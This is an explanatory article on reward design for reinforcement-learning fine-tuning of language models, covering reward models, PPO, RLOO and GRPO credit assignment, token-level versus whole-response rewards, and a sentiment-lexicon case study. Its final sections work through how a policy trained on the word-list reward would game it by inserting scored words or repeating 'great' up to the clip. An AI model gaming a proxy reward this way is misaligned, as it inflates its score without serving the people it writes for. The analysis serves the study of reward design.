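# Token-level rewards and whole-response judgments in language model fine-tuning

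## How a score on text becomes a change in a language model

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a stage of training in which a language model writes responses, a scoring rule gives each response a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring text more probable. Developers can build the reward by adding up values for parts of the text, such as tokens, sentences or reasoning steps. They can also use a whole-response reward, which is a single number from a judge of the complete response. Comparing the two first requires understanding how a score changes the model.

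A language model works on tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of a word. Given a prompt x, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampler draws one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until a special end-of-sequence token comes up. The text produced this way is the response, y. The model under training, seen as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability, is the policy, written π. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

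π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The logarithm of that probability is therefore a sum with one term per token. A response has about 500 tokens for a grade-school maths problem and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment (working out how much each token or step contributed to the result).

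### From preferences to a reward model

For maths and code, a program can often check the result and return 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is an outcome reward. No such program exists for a good summary or sensible advice, so developers collect preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a rater's verdict on which is better. The Bradley–Terry model turns these verdicts into scores. It assumes that every response has a score r, and that a rater prefers response A to response B with probability

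P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a prediction of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both leaves it unchanged, and a single score, such as 3, has no meaning by itself.

A reward model is a network that estimates r. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual design as a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training minimises −log P(preferred over rejected) across the dataset, which raises the probability that the formula gives to the raters' actual choices. The extra layer usually takes its input from the model's internal state at the last token. These models process text from left to right, so only the last position can draw on the whole response.

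Training algorithms follow the same convention, assigning the score to the last token and a reward of zero to every earlier token. Even a whole-response reward is therefore formally a sum of token rewards. Reward models score truncated text unpredictably. For responses that hit a length limit before the end-of-sequence token, Lambert recommends a fixed penalty instead.

### The penalty for drifting

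A reward model is only an approximation of its raters, and a policy that pursues its score without restraint tends to lose coherence. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the reference model π_ref, and penalise the policy for moving away from it. Training then maximises the average, over prompts and over the policy's own responses, of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

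The average of the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and the constant β sets how heavily it is penalized. The penalty becomes infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference model.

This objective has an exact solution, which Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, give in rearranged form:

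π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities again add up to one. To see why, substitute the formula into the objective. The quantity to be averaged becomes

β log Z(x) − β log( π(y | x) / π_opt(y | x) )

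The first term does not depend on the policy. The second averages to minus β times the KL divergence between π and π_opt, so its average is highest, at zero, when the two are equal.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The reference model gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1. With β = 1, the optimum raises the second response's probability to about 0.23. With β = 0.5 it reaches 0.45, and with β = 0.1 it exceeds 0.999. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

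Only the total reward of each response enters the formula. Two schemes that divide the same totals differently among the tokens therefore have the same optimum, though a policy may approach it at different speeds. In practice nobody can compute Z(x), because it sums over every possible text, so training approaches the optimum in small steps. Direct preference optimisation, a later method, avoids this problem by solving the formula for the reward. Lambert notes that many recent recipes for training reasoning models on checkable answers drop the KL penalty.

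### One choice or many

There are two standard ways to describe how a policy generates text. The first treats the complete response as a single action followed by a single reward, which reinforcement learning researchers call a bandit problem. The second is a token-level decision process, in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action is the next token. Appending that token gives the next state, so the only randomness is in the sampling of tokens.

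Both descriptions give every response the same probability and the same total reward, so the same policy is best under both. The token-level description also lets an algorithm assign a reward to a particular token or estimate how well an unfinished text is going. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that these additions serve little purpose when the only real reward is for the full response, and that the bandit description is then the natural one.

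Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, but language model training usually does not, even when it is described token by token. The score applies to the whole text, and Lambert sees no principled reason to give a token less weight because it came early.

### The policy gradient

Training has to find out how a small change in the model's weights would change the average reward. It cannot differentiate through the sampled text, since tokens are discrete. The policy gradient works with probabilities instead. For a response with total reward R, it changes the weights in the direction

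R × ( ∇ log π(y₁ | s₁) + ∇ log π(y₂ | s₂) + … )

where sₜ is the prompt plus everything before token t. Each gradient term is the direction that makes one sampled token more probable in its context. The reward multiplies it, so a large multiplier pushes hard and a negative one makes the token less probable. Averaged over many samples, these updates follow the true slope of the expected reward.

The algorithms below differ mainly in the multiplier, which Wang and colleagues call the gradient coefficient. Their scheme also covers ordinary imitation, or training on example texts, in which every token's multiplier is 1.

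R is a noisy multiplier, and there are two standard refinements. One replaces R with the reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards from token t onwards. Token t cannot affect earlier rewards, so their contribution to its update averages to zero. When the whole score is assigned to the last token, the reward-to-go equals R at every position, so this refinement has no effect.

The other refinement subtracts a baseline from the reward. The baseline is a number that may depend on the text so far but not on the next token. If every reward lies between 8 and 10, updates using raw rewards push up the probability of every sampled token, even in poor responses. After subtracting 9, responses that scored below 9 push their tokens' probabilities down instead. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one, so the baseline's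 effects cancel out when weighted by those probabilities.

The ideal baseline for most purposes is the value V(sₜ), the average reward-to-go from that point under the current policy. What remains after subtracting it estimates the advantage, which is how much better a token turns out than the average token at that point. Since appending a token has only one possible result, the advantage is

A(sₜ, yₜ) = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

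For a token with no reward of its own, this is the change in the expected final score that the token brings about.

### PPO, RLOO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm in early work on human feedback, trains a second network to estimate V at every token. It computes multipliers with generalized advantage estimation, which has a setting λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the multiplier is the one-step change in value just defined, and at λ = 1 it is the actual reward-to-go minus V(sₜ). Values in between blend the two, and Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default. PPO also reuses each batch of responses for several updates. To limit how far these updates move the model, it drops a token from the update once the token's probability has moved by a set proportion, often 20%, in the favoured direction.

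The value network adds to PPO's memory use. PPO may hold four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. The value network is also hard to train when only the last token carries a reward, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025).

Group methods instead sample several responses to the same prompt and use the group's scores as the baseline. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the average score of the other responses from each response's score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. If three of five responses are correct (score 1) and two are wrong (score 0), RLOO gives each correct response an advantage of 0.5 and each wrong one −0.75, while GRPO gives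 them 0.82 and −1.22. If all five are correct or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the scores do not change the model.

With an outcome reward, either method applies one advantage to every token in a response. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) makes this explicit for GRPO. Other parts of the update can still vary by token. GRPO usually adds a KL term for each token. The standard version also averages over the length of a response, so each token carries a quarter of the response's weight in a four-token response and a seventh in a seven-token response.

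### A four-token example

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the policy writes four tokens: "Well", a comma, "Canberra" and a full stop. The answer is right and scores 1 at the end. The policy answers this prompt correctly 50% of the time overall, but only 40% of the time after opening with "Well". Once it has written "Canberra", its chance of being correct is 90%, because it might still take the answer back. These percentages are the values V, and the response belongs to the group of five above. Without the KL penalty, length averaging and PPO's limit on updates, the multipliers on each token's gradient are as follows.

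| Token | V before the token | RLOO | GRPO | Value function, λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.82 | −0.1 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| , | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.6 |
| Canberra | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| . | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Setting λ = 0 distributes the credit as one would want, with most going to "Canberra" and a small penalty going to "Well" even though the response succeeded. The four numbers add up to 0.5, which is the final score minus the value at the start. Under RLOO and GRPO, "Well" gets as much credit as "Canberra".

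The uniform multiplier points updates in the right direction on average, but training needs more samples to average out the errors in individual responses. With a baseline of 0.5, "Well" gets +0.5 in the 40% of cases that end correctly and −0.5 in the other 60%. The average is −0.1, exactly its advantage. The full stop's surplus credit also cancels, since any other token in that position would on average have received the same surplus.

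The λ = 0 column depends on accurate values. If the value network wrongly put the chance of success after "Well" at 60%, the token would get +0.1 every time, and more samples would not correct the error. At the common setting of λ = 0.95, the multipliers are close to those for λ = 1, so "Well" is rewarded in this sample even when the values are accurate. PPO at this setting is therefore less precise about single tokens than one might expect from its value network.

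Ahmadian and colleagues tested this trade-off on models of about 7 billion parameters. The reward that PPO reached fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1 to 0. For each algorithm, they also measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to reference summaries. A policy gradient that treated the whole response as one action won 70.7% of the time, a token-level version with a learned baseline 70.4%, PPO 67.6%, and RLOO with four samples per prompt 77.9%.

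The PPO figures may make the alternatives look better than they are. On a dialogue task in the same study, PPO's responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, against about 60 for RLOO, which suggests that something went wrong in that run. The near-tie between the first two methods is better evidence that token-level modelling added little there, but the responses were short and there were no intermediate rewards. Zhang calls equal credit for every token a crude approximation that still works for shorter responses.

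## What it means for a reward to be a sum over tokens

A reward that adds two points for every use of the word "great" is a sum over tokens, and so is a whole-response score placed on the last token. They behave very differently because the term at the last token can depend on the complete response, while each term for "great" depends on only one word. Rewards fall into four classes by how much text each term may depend on.

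### Four classes of reward

A context-free sum gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed value w and adds the values up:

R(x, y) = w(y₁) + w(y₂) + … + w(y_T)

With this kind of reward, a word has the same value in every sentence and for every prompt. One example is the sum of a response's word scores from a sentiment lexicon, a list of positive and negative words.

A sum over isolated segments cuts the response into segments g₁ to g_K, such as sentences, and scores each one without looking at the others:

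R(x, y) = u(x, g₁) + u(x, g₂) + … + u(x, g_K)

The scorer may still consult the prompt or a source document. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, describe fact-checking programs that work much like this, splitting a text into small factual claims, checking each one separately and combining the verdicts.

A prefix-conditioned sum has one term per token, and each term may depend on the prompt and on all the text up to and including that token:

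R(x, y) = r(x; y₁) + r(x, y₁; y₂) + r(x, y₁, y₂; y₃) + …

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses a sum of token rewards as the score in the Bradley–Terry formula. The terms can also cover segments longer than a token, as long as each term is allowed to depend on the earlier text.

An unrestricted whole-response reward can be any function R(x, y). Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) call this a global scoring function in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*. They note that the network computing it can use the entire text at every position, including what comes later. A local scoring function, which rates the next token, can use only the earlier text.

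Other classes lie in between. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, a theoretical study from 2026, assumes that each term depends on the prompt and a fixed number of neighbouring tokens. With a window of two words, such a sum can give "not good" its own value, but in "not particularly good" the value of "good" cannot depend on "not".

### Any whole-response reward is a prefix-conditioned sum

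A prefix-conditioned sum looks weaker than a whole-response reward, since none of its terms can depend on later text. The two classes are in fact equally expressive, and the proof is short. Choose any function F of the prompt and the text so far that is zero before the first token and equals R(x, y) when the response is complete. Then give each token the change in F that it brings about:

r_t = F(x, y₁ … y_t) − F(x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

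Each term depends only on the prompt, the earlier text and the current token. In the total, every intermediate value of F appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These values cancel, which leaves

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = F(complete response) − F(empty response) = R(x, y)

The converse is immediate. A prefix-conditioned sum assigns one number to each complete response, so it is itself a whole-response reward.

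A suitable F always exists. The simplest is zero until the end-of-sequence token, where it becomes R. This gives the usual arrangement, which *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) states formally. Blondel and colleagues rely on the same choice when they assume that every reward is a sum of next-token rewards.

Other choices of F spread the reward across tokens. Suppose a judge gives a score of −1 to the restaurant review "The soup was good once". The table compares the simplest F with one that equals the judge's score for the text so far.

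| Text added | F, zero until the end | Term | F, score of the text so far | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| good | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| once | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| end of sequence | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The terms in each column add up to −1. The term for "once" is −3 because the word turns praise into a complaint here, even though it has no sentiment of its own.

The terms must be changes in F, not its levels. Adding the levels of the running score gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, which is the wrong total. It also counts the running score again at every further token, so the result depends on how long the text continues after each point.

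Starting F at zero is only a convenience. If F starts at another value, such as the average score for the prompt, the terms add up to R minus that value. This shifts the total for every response to the prompt by the same amount, so comparisons between those responses don't change.

Suppose two token-level rewards, each scoring a token given the text before it, add up to the same total for every complete response. Then the difference between them at each token equals the change in some function of the text so far. The value of that function at any point is the sum of the differences up to that point. Reinforcement learning researchers call adding such changes to a reward potential-based shaping, and Rafailov and colleagues treat two token rewards as equivalent when they differ in this way.

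Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, prove a version of the telescoping identity for rewards computed from learned features of the text. Their proof assumes that the features distinguish different prefixes. If a network's features at "good" are the same whether or not "not" came before it, the reward term for "good" doesn't depend on that part of the prefix.

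Both classes also fail to fit preferences that form a cycle. Suppose pooled raters prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability two thirds. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that probability corresponds to a lead of log 2, or about 0.69 points, so A would have to lead B, B lead C, and C lead A by 0.69 each. No three scores can do this, because the differences around the cycle must add up to zero. Dong and colleagues use this example to show that no single score can fit all such preferences, even if it is based on the complete response.

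The identity guarantees that suitable terms exist, but not that they are as easy to learn as a single score for the whole response. One term may have to account for the entire judgment. Tokens can also be too small to interpret on their own. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 contains fragments such as "Brit" and "cod". A left-to-right reward model has to score such a fragment before its meaning is clear, because what it contributes depends on the tokens after it.

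### Why fixed word values are weaker

Four two-word phrases are enough to prove that a context-free sum cannot express every preference. Adding up the word values gives

R(not good) + R(very bad) = w(not) + w(good) + w(very) + w(bad) = R(not bad) + R(very good)

Any sensible judge of restaurant reviews would score both phrases on the left negatively and both on the right positively, so the two sides cannot be equal.

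Changing the judge's scale would not help, because the rankings alone produce a contradiction. Ranking "not bad" above "not good" requires w(bad) > w(good), while ranking "very good" above "very bad" requires w(good) > w(bad). If the training data contains both comparisons equally often and the raters always agree, the best Bradley–Terry fit sets the two values equal and predicts 50% for each comparison, which is no better than chance.

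*The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) reports human sentiment scores for 3,207 words and short phrases. Annotators picked the most positive and the most negative of four items at a time, and the researchers converted these choices into scores from −1 to 1. On average, putting "not" before a positive word lowered its score by 0.959, and putting it before a negative word raised the score by 0.735. A context-free sum can't reproduce both changes because it gives "not" the same value in each case.

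The same modifier can also affect two positive words in opposite ways. "Good" scored 0.556 and "better" 0.486, a difference that people can barely perceive. "Never good" scored −0.542, but "never better" scored 0.666. If "never" added a fixed value, "never good" would score 0.07 higher than "never better", but it scored 1.21 lower.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad also tested two common rules for negation: reversing the sign of the negated word's score, and moving the score a fixed distance towards the opposite sign. Neither fits the ratings well. A prefix-conditioned sum needs no such rule, because the term for "better" can take one value after "never" and another elsewhere.

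Context-free sums also ignore word order. "The patient is not tired but sick" and "The patient is not sick but tired" contain the same words, so they receive the same total whatever the word values are.

Each repetition of a word adds its full score to the total. If "excellent" is the highest-scoring word and is worth one point, ten copies are worth ten points, and the highest-scoring text of any given length is "excellent" repeated. Dividing the total by the length keeps the score from growing with length, but a response made up entirely of "excellent" still gets the top score. A prefix-conditioned term can add points for the first use and subtract points for later ones.

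### Segments scored in isolation

Scoring longer segments solves the problem inside each segment, because a scorer that receives "not good" as one unit can rate it correctly. The interaction test then applies to whole segments.

Take an email that opens with the day of a meeting and closes with "See you on Monday" or "See you on Tuesday". The prompt leaves the choice of day open. A sum over isolated sentences requires

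R(Monday … Monday) + R(Tuesday … Tuesday) = R(Monday … Tuesday) + R(Tuesday … Monday)

A judge who penalises contradictions gives the consistent emails on the left a higher total. Each sentence is acceptable by itself, so no set of sentence scores can reproduce that judgment.

Zheng and colleagues tested fact-checkers on a related problem with a dataset, MontageLie. They started from 1,303 accurate summaries of books and television episodes and had a language model split each summary into events. They then shuffled the events and had the model write them as a new story. The events remain true, but their order suggests false causes. In one example, the new order implies that Amy's outing with John provoked Mike's violence, although the violence came first.

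The researchers measured how well each checker separated accurate summaries from misleading ones, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. FactScore, which checks small claims one by one, scored 50.45% using GPT-4o mini. The same model scored 64.23% when it judged the complete text against the source, the best result among the existing methods. Checking claims in isolation therefore missed the problem almost completely, but seeing the whole text did not ensure that a small model from 2024 would find it. The researchers' own method, DoveScore, checks the order of events as well as the individual facts, and beat the other claim-by-claim and sentence-by-sentence methods by over 8%.

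Splitting can also lose meaning within a single claim. A statement may be logically sound and still mislead, because readers infer more than it says. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covered to guarantee that splitting a claim into smaller ones preserves its truth.

### Where a prefix-conditioned sum puts the penalty

A prefix-conditioned sum can express all of these judgments, but it restricts which tokens can carry the penalty. If two responses begin with the same text, their terms for that text are identical, so the whole difference between their rewards must come from the first token where they differ or from later tokens.

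If an email announces a meeting on Monday and ends "See you on Tuesday", the penalty for the contradiction falls on "Tuesday" or a later token, because a consistent version is identical up to that word. The penalty falls there even if the sender meant Tuesday all along and made the mistake in the opening sentence. Its position therefore shows where the contradiction was completed, which may not be where the writer went wrong.

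A token-level reward can still penalize an opening for the risk of a later contradiction. If the policy often contradicts itself after a certain opening, F can drop there by the expected penalty. F then rises by the same amount over the later tokens if no contradiction occurs, or falls by the rest of the penalty if one does.

The last sentence of a text can reveal that the earlier ones were ironic and reverse their value. For example, a restaurant review might read "The service was unforgettable. We had plenty of time to talk. The starters arrived at midnight." A scorer that reads each sentence in isolation might give +1, +1 and −1, for a total of +1, while a judge of the complete review might give −2. If F is the judge's score for the text so far, and each sentence receives the change in F, the three sentences receive +1, +1 and −4. The −4 cancels the two points of apparent praise and subtracts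 two more for the complaint. If the prompt had asked for sarcasm, the last sentence might instead earn a large positive term for completing the joke.

Training does not reward the false praise, despite the early positive terms. With the reward-to-go as the multiplier, tokens in the first sentence receive 1 + 1 − 4 = −2, the same as if the whole score came at the end. Blondel and colleagues derive a similar result for the best policy, where a token's score is its immediate reward plus a value that combines all possible continuations. A token with no reward of its own can therefore become more probable because of what it makes possible later.

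A penalty for an omission is harder to assign to a particular token because the missing text has no tokens. Suppose a clinical note should mention a penicillin allergy but never does. The model can still mention it until the note ends, so the omission becomes final only with the end-of-sequence token. That token is the natural place for a one-point penalty because its reward term can depend on the complete note.

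The reward can express the same preference by adding one point at the first mention of the allergy instead of applying the penalty at the end. Every note's total then rises by one point, so no comparison between notes changes. A prefix-conditioned term can limit this bonus to the first mention because it can depend on whether the allergy came up earlier. A sum over isolated segments would add the bonus for every sentence that mentions the allergy, and a fixed value for "penicillin" would also reward a note prescribing the drug.

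The judge still has to notice that something is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studies language models that judge AI-written clinical notes. When a panel rechecked possible errors, it upheld 32.2% of the reported wrong doses, 24.6% of the reported fabrications and only 6.1% of the reported omissions. The paper's proposed explanation is that a judge looking for evidence can quote a wrong dose but has nothing to quote for an omission.

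*AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models can detect omitted text. They did poorly, but inserting a placeholder at each gap helped substantially. A judge of clinical notes cannot use placeholders, because placing them requires knowing what is missing. In the clinical study, an automated search for better judging instructions produced a more practical remedy, listing the items and checking for each one. The judge then checks whether each item is present instead of searching for gaps, much as the bonus for a first mention replaces a penalty for omission.

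### Label, form and credit

The phrase "token-level reward" can refer to the labels people provide, the form of the reward, or how training distributes credit, which are three separate choices.

The label is the information that a rater or checker supplies, which may be one verdict on a complete response or a mark for every step. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) distinguish these two kinds of data from the kind of reward model that developers train on them. They show how to fit a step-level reward when the data contains only the total for each solution. They choose the reward function whose summed step scores have the smallest squared error against the recorded totals. The resulting model scores every step, even though no individual steps were labelled.

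A reward's form is its class, which can be context-free, isolated, prefix-conditioned or unrestricted. Credit is the multiplier on each token's gradient during training, and it need not match where the reward is placed. In *Revisiting Numerical Forecasting Models for Language-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2026), a model writes predicted paths as tokens and receives its entire reward on the last token, but every token gets the same return.

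Standard training is consistent in learning a reward for the complete response and then optimising the policy token by token, although Rafailov and colleagues see a contradiction there. The reward is defined over the whole response, and the value network only assigns credit by estimating how much each token contributed to that reward.

Yin and colleagues answer all three questions differently. Their labels are ordinary preferences between complete responses. Their reward model scores short segments, each in the context of the text before it. A new segment begins wherever a language model is especially uncertain about the next token, on the theory that words within a phrase are easier to predict than the start of a new one. To train the reward model, they average the segment scores of each response and fit the averages to the preferences. To assign credit, they divide each segment's score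 evenly among its tokens, then run PPO.

| Set-up | Label | Form of the reward | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a standard reward model | One verdict per pair of responses | Whole-response | Varies by token, through the value network |
| GRPO with an answer checker | Correct or incorrect | Whole-response | Same advantage for every token |
| Sentiment word list with RLOO | A fixed value for each word | Context-free sum | Same advantage for every token |
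| Yin and colleagues | One verdict per pair of responses | Prefix-conditioned sum over segments | Even split within each segment, then PPO |

The word list is the most local form of reward because it gives points to specific words, but RLOO assigns credit in the least local way, with the same multiplier for every token in a response. "The" therefore receives the same multiplier as "excellent", even though the program can identify exactly which words earned the points.

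Dividing a segment's score evenly among its tokens makes the first token's share depend on how the segment ends, so the token rewards are no longer strictly prefix-conditioned. Reward-to-go leaves out earlier rewards because a token is assumed not to affect them. But the last token of a four-token segment affects all four shares, and its reward-to-go includes only one of them, so the update counts a quarter of its effect on the segment's score.

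### Dividing by position or by criterion

All the sums so far divide a reward by position in the text. A reward can also be a sum over criteria:

R(x, y) = a × accuracy(x, y) + b × tone(x, y) + c × brevity(x, y)

Here a, b and c are weights, and each criterion can depend on the complete response, so the sum can penalise a contradiction or an omission as easily as a single overall score can. A rubric, which lists criteria and the points for each, often has this form.

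Developers can score different qualities at different levels, for example by checking accuracy sentence by sentence and judging tone on the whole response. Only the accuracy score is then limited by judging each sentence in isolation.

A sum over criteria can still fail an interaction test of its own. If accuracy and tone contribute separately, then

R(correct, friendly) + R(wrong, curt) = R(correct, curt) + R(wrong, friendly)

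A judge might like friendliness in a correct answer but mark it down in a wrong one, where it makes the error more persuasive. Adding separate scores for friendliness and correctness can't reproduce that judgment. The designer can keep the reward a sum by adding a criterion for the combination, such as whether the tone suits the reliability of the answer.

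## Rewards that ignore context, shown on a sentiment word list

A list of positive and negative words is a convenient reward for research because the correct value of every word is known in advance. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, used such a list to train three small models with 70 to 160 million parameters (Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m). The models continued the openings of IMDb film reviews, with PPO training that rewarded positive wording. The researchers then looked for traces of the word values in the models' internal activity.

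The reward for a text s was

R(s) = clip( (1/5) × ( V(word 1) + V(word 2) + … ), −10, +10 )

V is a word's score in VADER, a public sentiment lexicon whose values run from −4 to +4. Words outside the lexicon add nothing. The clip limits the total to between −10 and 10. Marks and colleagues added it because PPO training collapsed when rewards were unbounded. The sum also includes the words of the opening, but these add the same amount for every continuation, so they matter only when the total is near a bound.

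The score is a context-free sum of word values between the bounds, but extra words don't change it while the sum stays beyond them. For example, a text that already has 55 lexicon points could add "terrible", worth −2.1, and still score 10.

### What the full VADER tool adds

Hutto and Gilbert (2014) built the *VADER* lexicon for social media posts. Ten raters scored each of more than 9,000 words, abbreviations and emoticons without seeing them in a sentence. The researchers averaged the ratings and kept about 7,500 entries, dropping those with an average of zero or too much disagreement. "Great" scored 3.1, "good" 1.9, "okay" 0.9 and "horrible" −2.5.

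Besides its lexicon, VADER has five rules, which cover exclamation marks, capital letters, intensifiers such as "extremely", the word "but", and negation. *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, gives the exact numbers for the version in the Python library NLTK. A negation up to three words before a scored word multiplies that word's value by −0.74. An intensifier directly before the word moves its value 0.293 further from zero. "But" halves the scores before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5.

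Marks and colleagues used the word values without the rules. The GDELT Project's *VADER Sentiment Lexicon Now Available in GCAM* describes the same simplification in a system that scores news. The table shows how leaving out the rules affects the scores of some short texts, counting only words whose values appear in the two papers.

| Text | Plain sum | Reward | Sum with VADER's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
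| not great | 3.1 | 0.62 | −2.29 |
| extremely good | 1.9 | 0.38 | 2.19 |
| The food here is great, but the service is horrible | 0.6 | 0.12 | −2.20 |
| There was precious little to like | 4.2 | 0.84 | 3.92 |
| A great many lost their homes | 1.8 | 0.36 | 1.80 |
| the weak nuclear force | −1.9 | −0.38 | −1.90 |

The rules correct the signs of "not great" and the restaurant sentence, but they barely help with the last three texts, where a word has a different sense from the one its raters had in mind. "Precious little" means "hardly any", "a great many" is a quantity, and the weak nuclear force is a topic in physics. VADER treats "little" as weakening only the scored words after it, so it takes 0.28 off the score for "like" and leaves the 2.7 points for "precious" unchanged.

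Hutto and Gilbert illustrate the problem with the word "catch", which is negative when a contract has a catch and neutral when a fisherman sells his catch.

The full tool also limits how much repeating a word can raise the score. According to vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring*, the tool scales the adjusted sum to between −1 and +1. The NLTK code does this by dividing the sum S by √(S² + 15). One "great" then scores 0.62, almost exactly what it scores under the reward of Marks and colleagues. A second adds 0.22 and a third 0.08, whereas in the plain sum each one adds another 0.62.

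### A good measure can be a poor reward

VADER works well on the kind of text it was made for. On about 4,000 tweets, its scores had a correlation of 0.881 with the average rating from 20 people, compared with 0.888 for a single rater. The rules account for only part of this success. When Hutto and Gilbert applied them to several lexicons and machine-learning methods, the correlation rose by an average of 5.2% and classification accuracy by 2.1%. *SentiBench* (Ribeiro, Araújo and colleagues, 2015) found larger gains from adding the rules to nine other lexicons, but its baseline was cruder, averaging positive and negative word counts.

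Word lists can measure sentiment well because people who write "great" usually mean praise, and the exceptions are too few to weaken the correlation much over thousands of tweets. However, that association depends on the kind of text, so it can fail on other kinds.

*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides an extreme case. The dataset contains 192 short stories that convey strong emotions through events, without naming the emotions. In one, a father finds his daughter's college fund empty and his brother's signature on the withdrawal form. On these stories, the full VADER tool gave median scores of −0.45 for amazement and −0.19 for admiration, but slightly positive scores for rage, grief and loathing. By Keeman's count, the sign was wrong for six of the eight emotions. The strongly scored words in the dataset included "hand" (40 occurrences) and "block" (23).

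Keeman chose the stories to make word lists fail, so they are weak evidence of how well the lists work on ordinary reviews. But reinforcement learning changes the texts that the list scores, and the rare texts it scores wrongly matter more if the policy learns to produce them.

### What the reward favours

Marks and colleagues set the KL coefficient β to 0.5. The best policy's factor on each response's reference probability, exp(R/β), is then exp(2R). A word with lexicon value v adds v/5 to the reward, so between the bounds each use of it contributes a factor of

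exp(2v/5) = exp(0.4v)

| Word | Lexicon value | Added reward | Factor on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 3.1 | 0.62 | 3.46 |
| precious | 2.7 | 0.54 | 2.94 |
| like | 1.5 | 0.30 | 1.82 |
| lost | −1.3 | −0.26 | 0.59 |
| weak | −1.9 | −0.38 | 0.47 |

The factor applies to the relative odds of two responses whose other words have the same total value. It is the same whichever sense the word is used in.

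"Precious little to like" and "very little to like" make the same complaint, but the first scores 2.7 points higher on the lexicon sum because it contains "precious". If the reference model chooses "precious" in 10% of these cases and "very" in 90%, the optimal policy chooses "precious" in about 25%. This raises the reward without making the review more favorable. Similarly, the optimal policy raises the probability of "A great many lost their homes" relative to "Many lost their homes" by a factor of 3.46, although the first sentence describes a larger disaster.

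The reward penalizes "weak" even when it is the accurate word. A paragraph that names the weak nuclear force four times has its odds multiplied by 0.47 four times, or by about 0.05 in total. The optimal policy would therefore often avoid the term or change the subject. This would rarely have come up in the actual training, because few film reviews discuss particle physics, but a developer who used the same reward for a general assistant would face this problem.

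Repeating a word of praise also raises the reward until it reaches the clip. Sixteen uses of "great" score 9.92, and the seventeenth adds only 0.08 because the clip limits the reward to 10. At that point, the reward has made the response's odds relative to a text that scores zero more than 400 million times higher.

These figures assume that β stays at 0.5 and that training reaches the optimum, but neither is certain. Marks and colleagues used the software library TRL, which by default adjusted β during training, so 0.5 may have been only the starting value. The learning rate was also low, at one millionth, so a policy in the middle of training may have moved only part of the way to the optimum.

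### How the reference model limits the damage

The factor of 400 million multiplies the reference model's probability for the text, which can be far smaller than one in 400 million. Suppose the reference model gives a second "great" after "a great" a probability of 1%, and the rest goes to unscored words. Considering this word alone, the optimum raises the probability to about 3.4%. Low reference probabilities also hold back a third and a fourth "great". The repetitive text becomes more likely than ordinary text only if the reference model gives each new "great", on average, more than about 29% (1/3.46) of the probability of the ordinary text it replaces.

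This protection is weakest once a loop has started. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, and small models are especially prone to repetition. If the reference model gives an eleventh "great" in a row a 50% chance, the optimum gives it about 78%, even before counting the reward from further repetitions.

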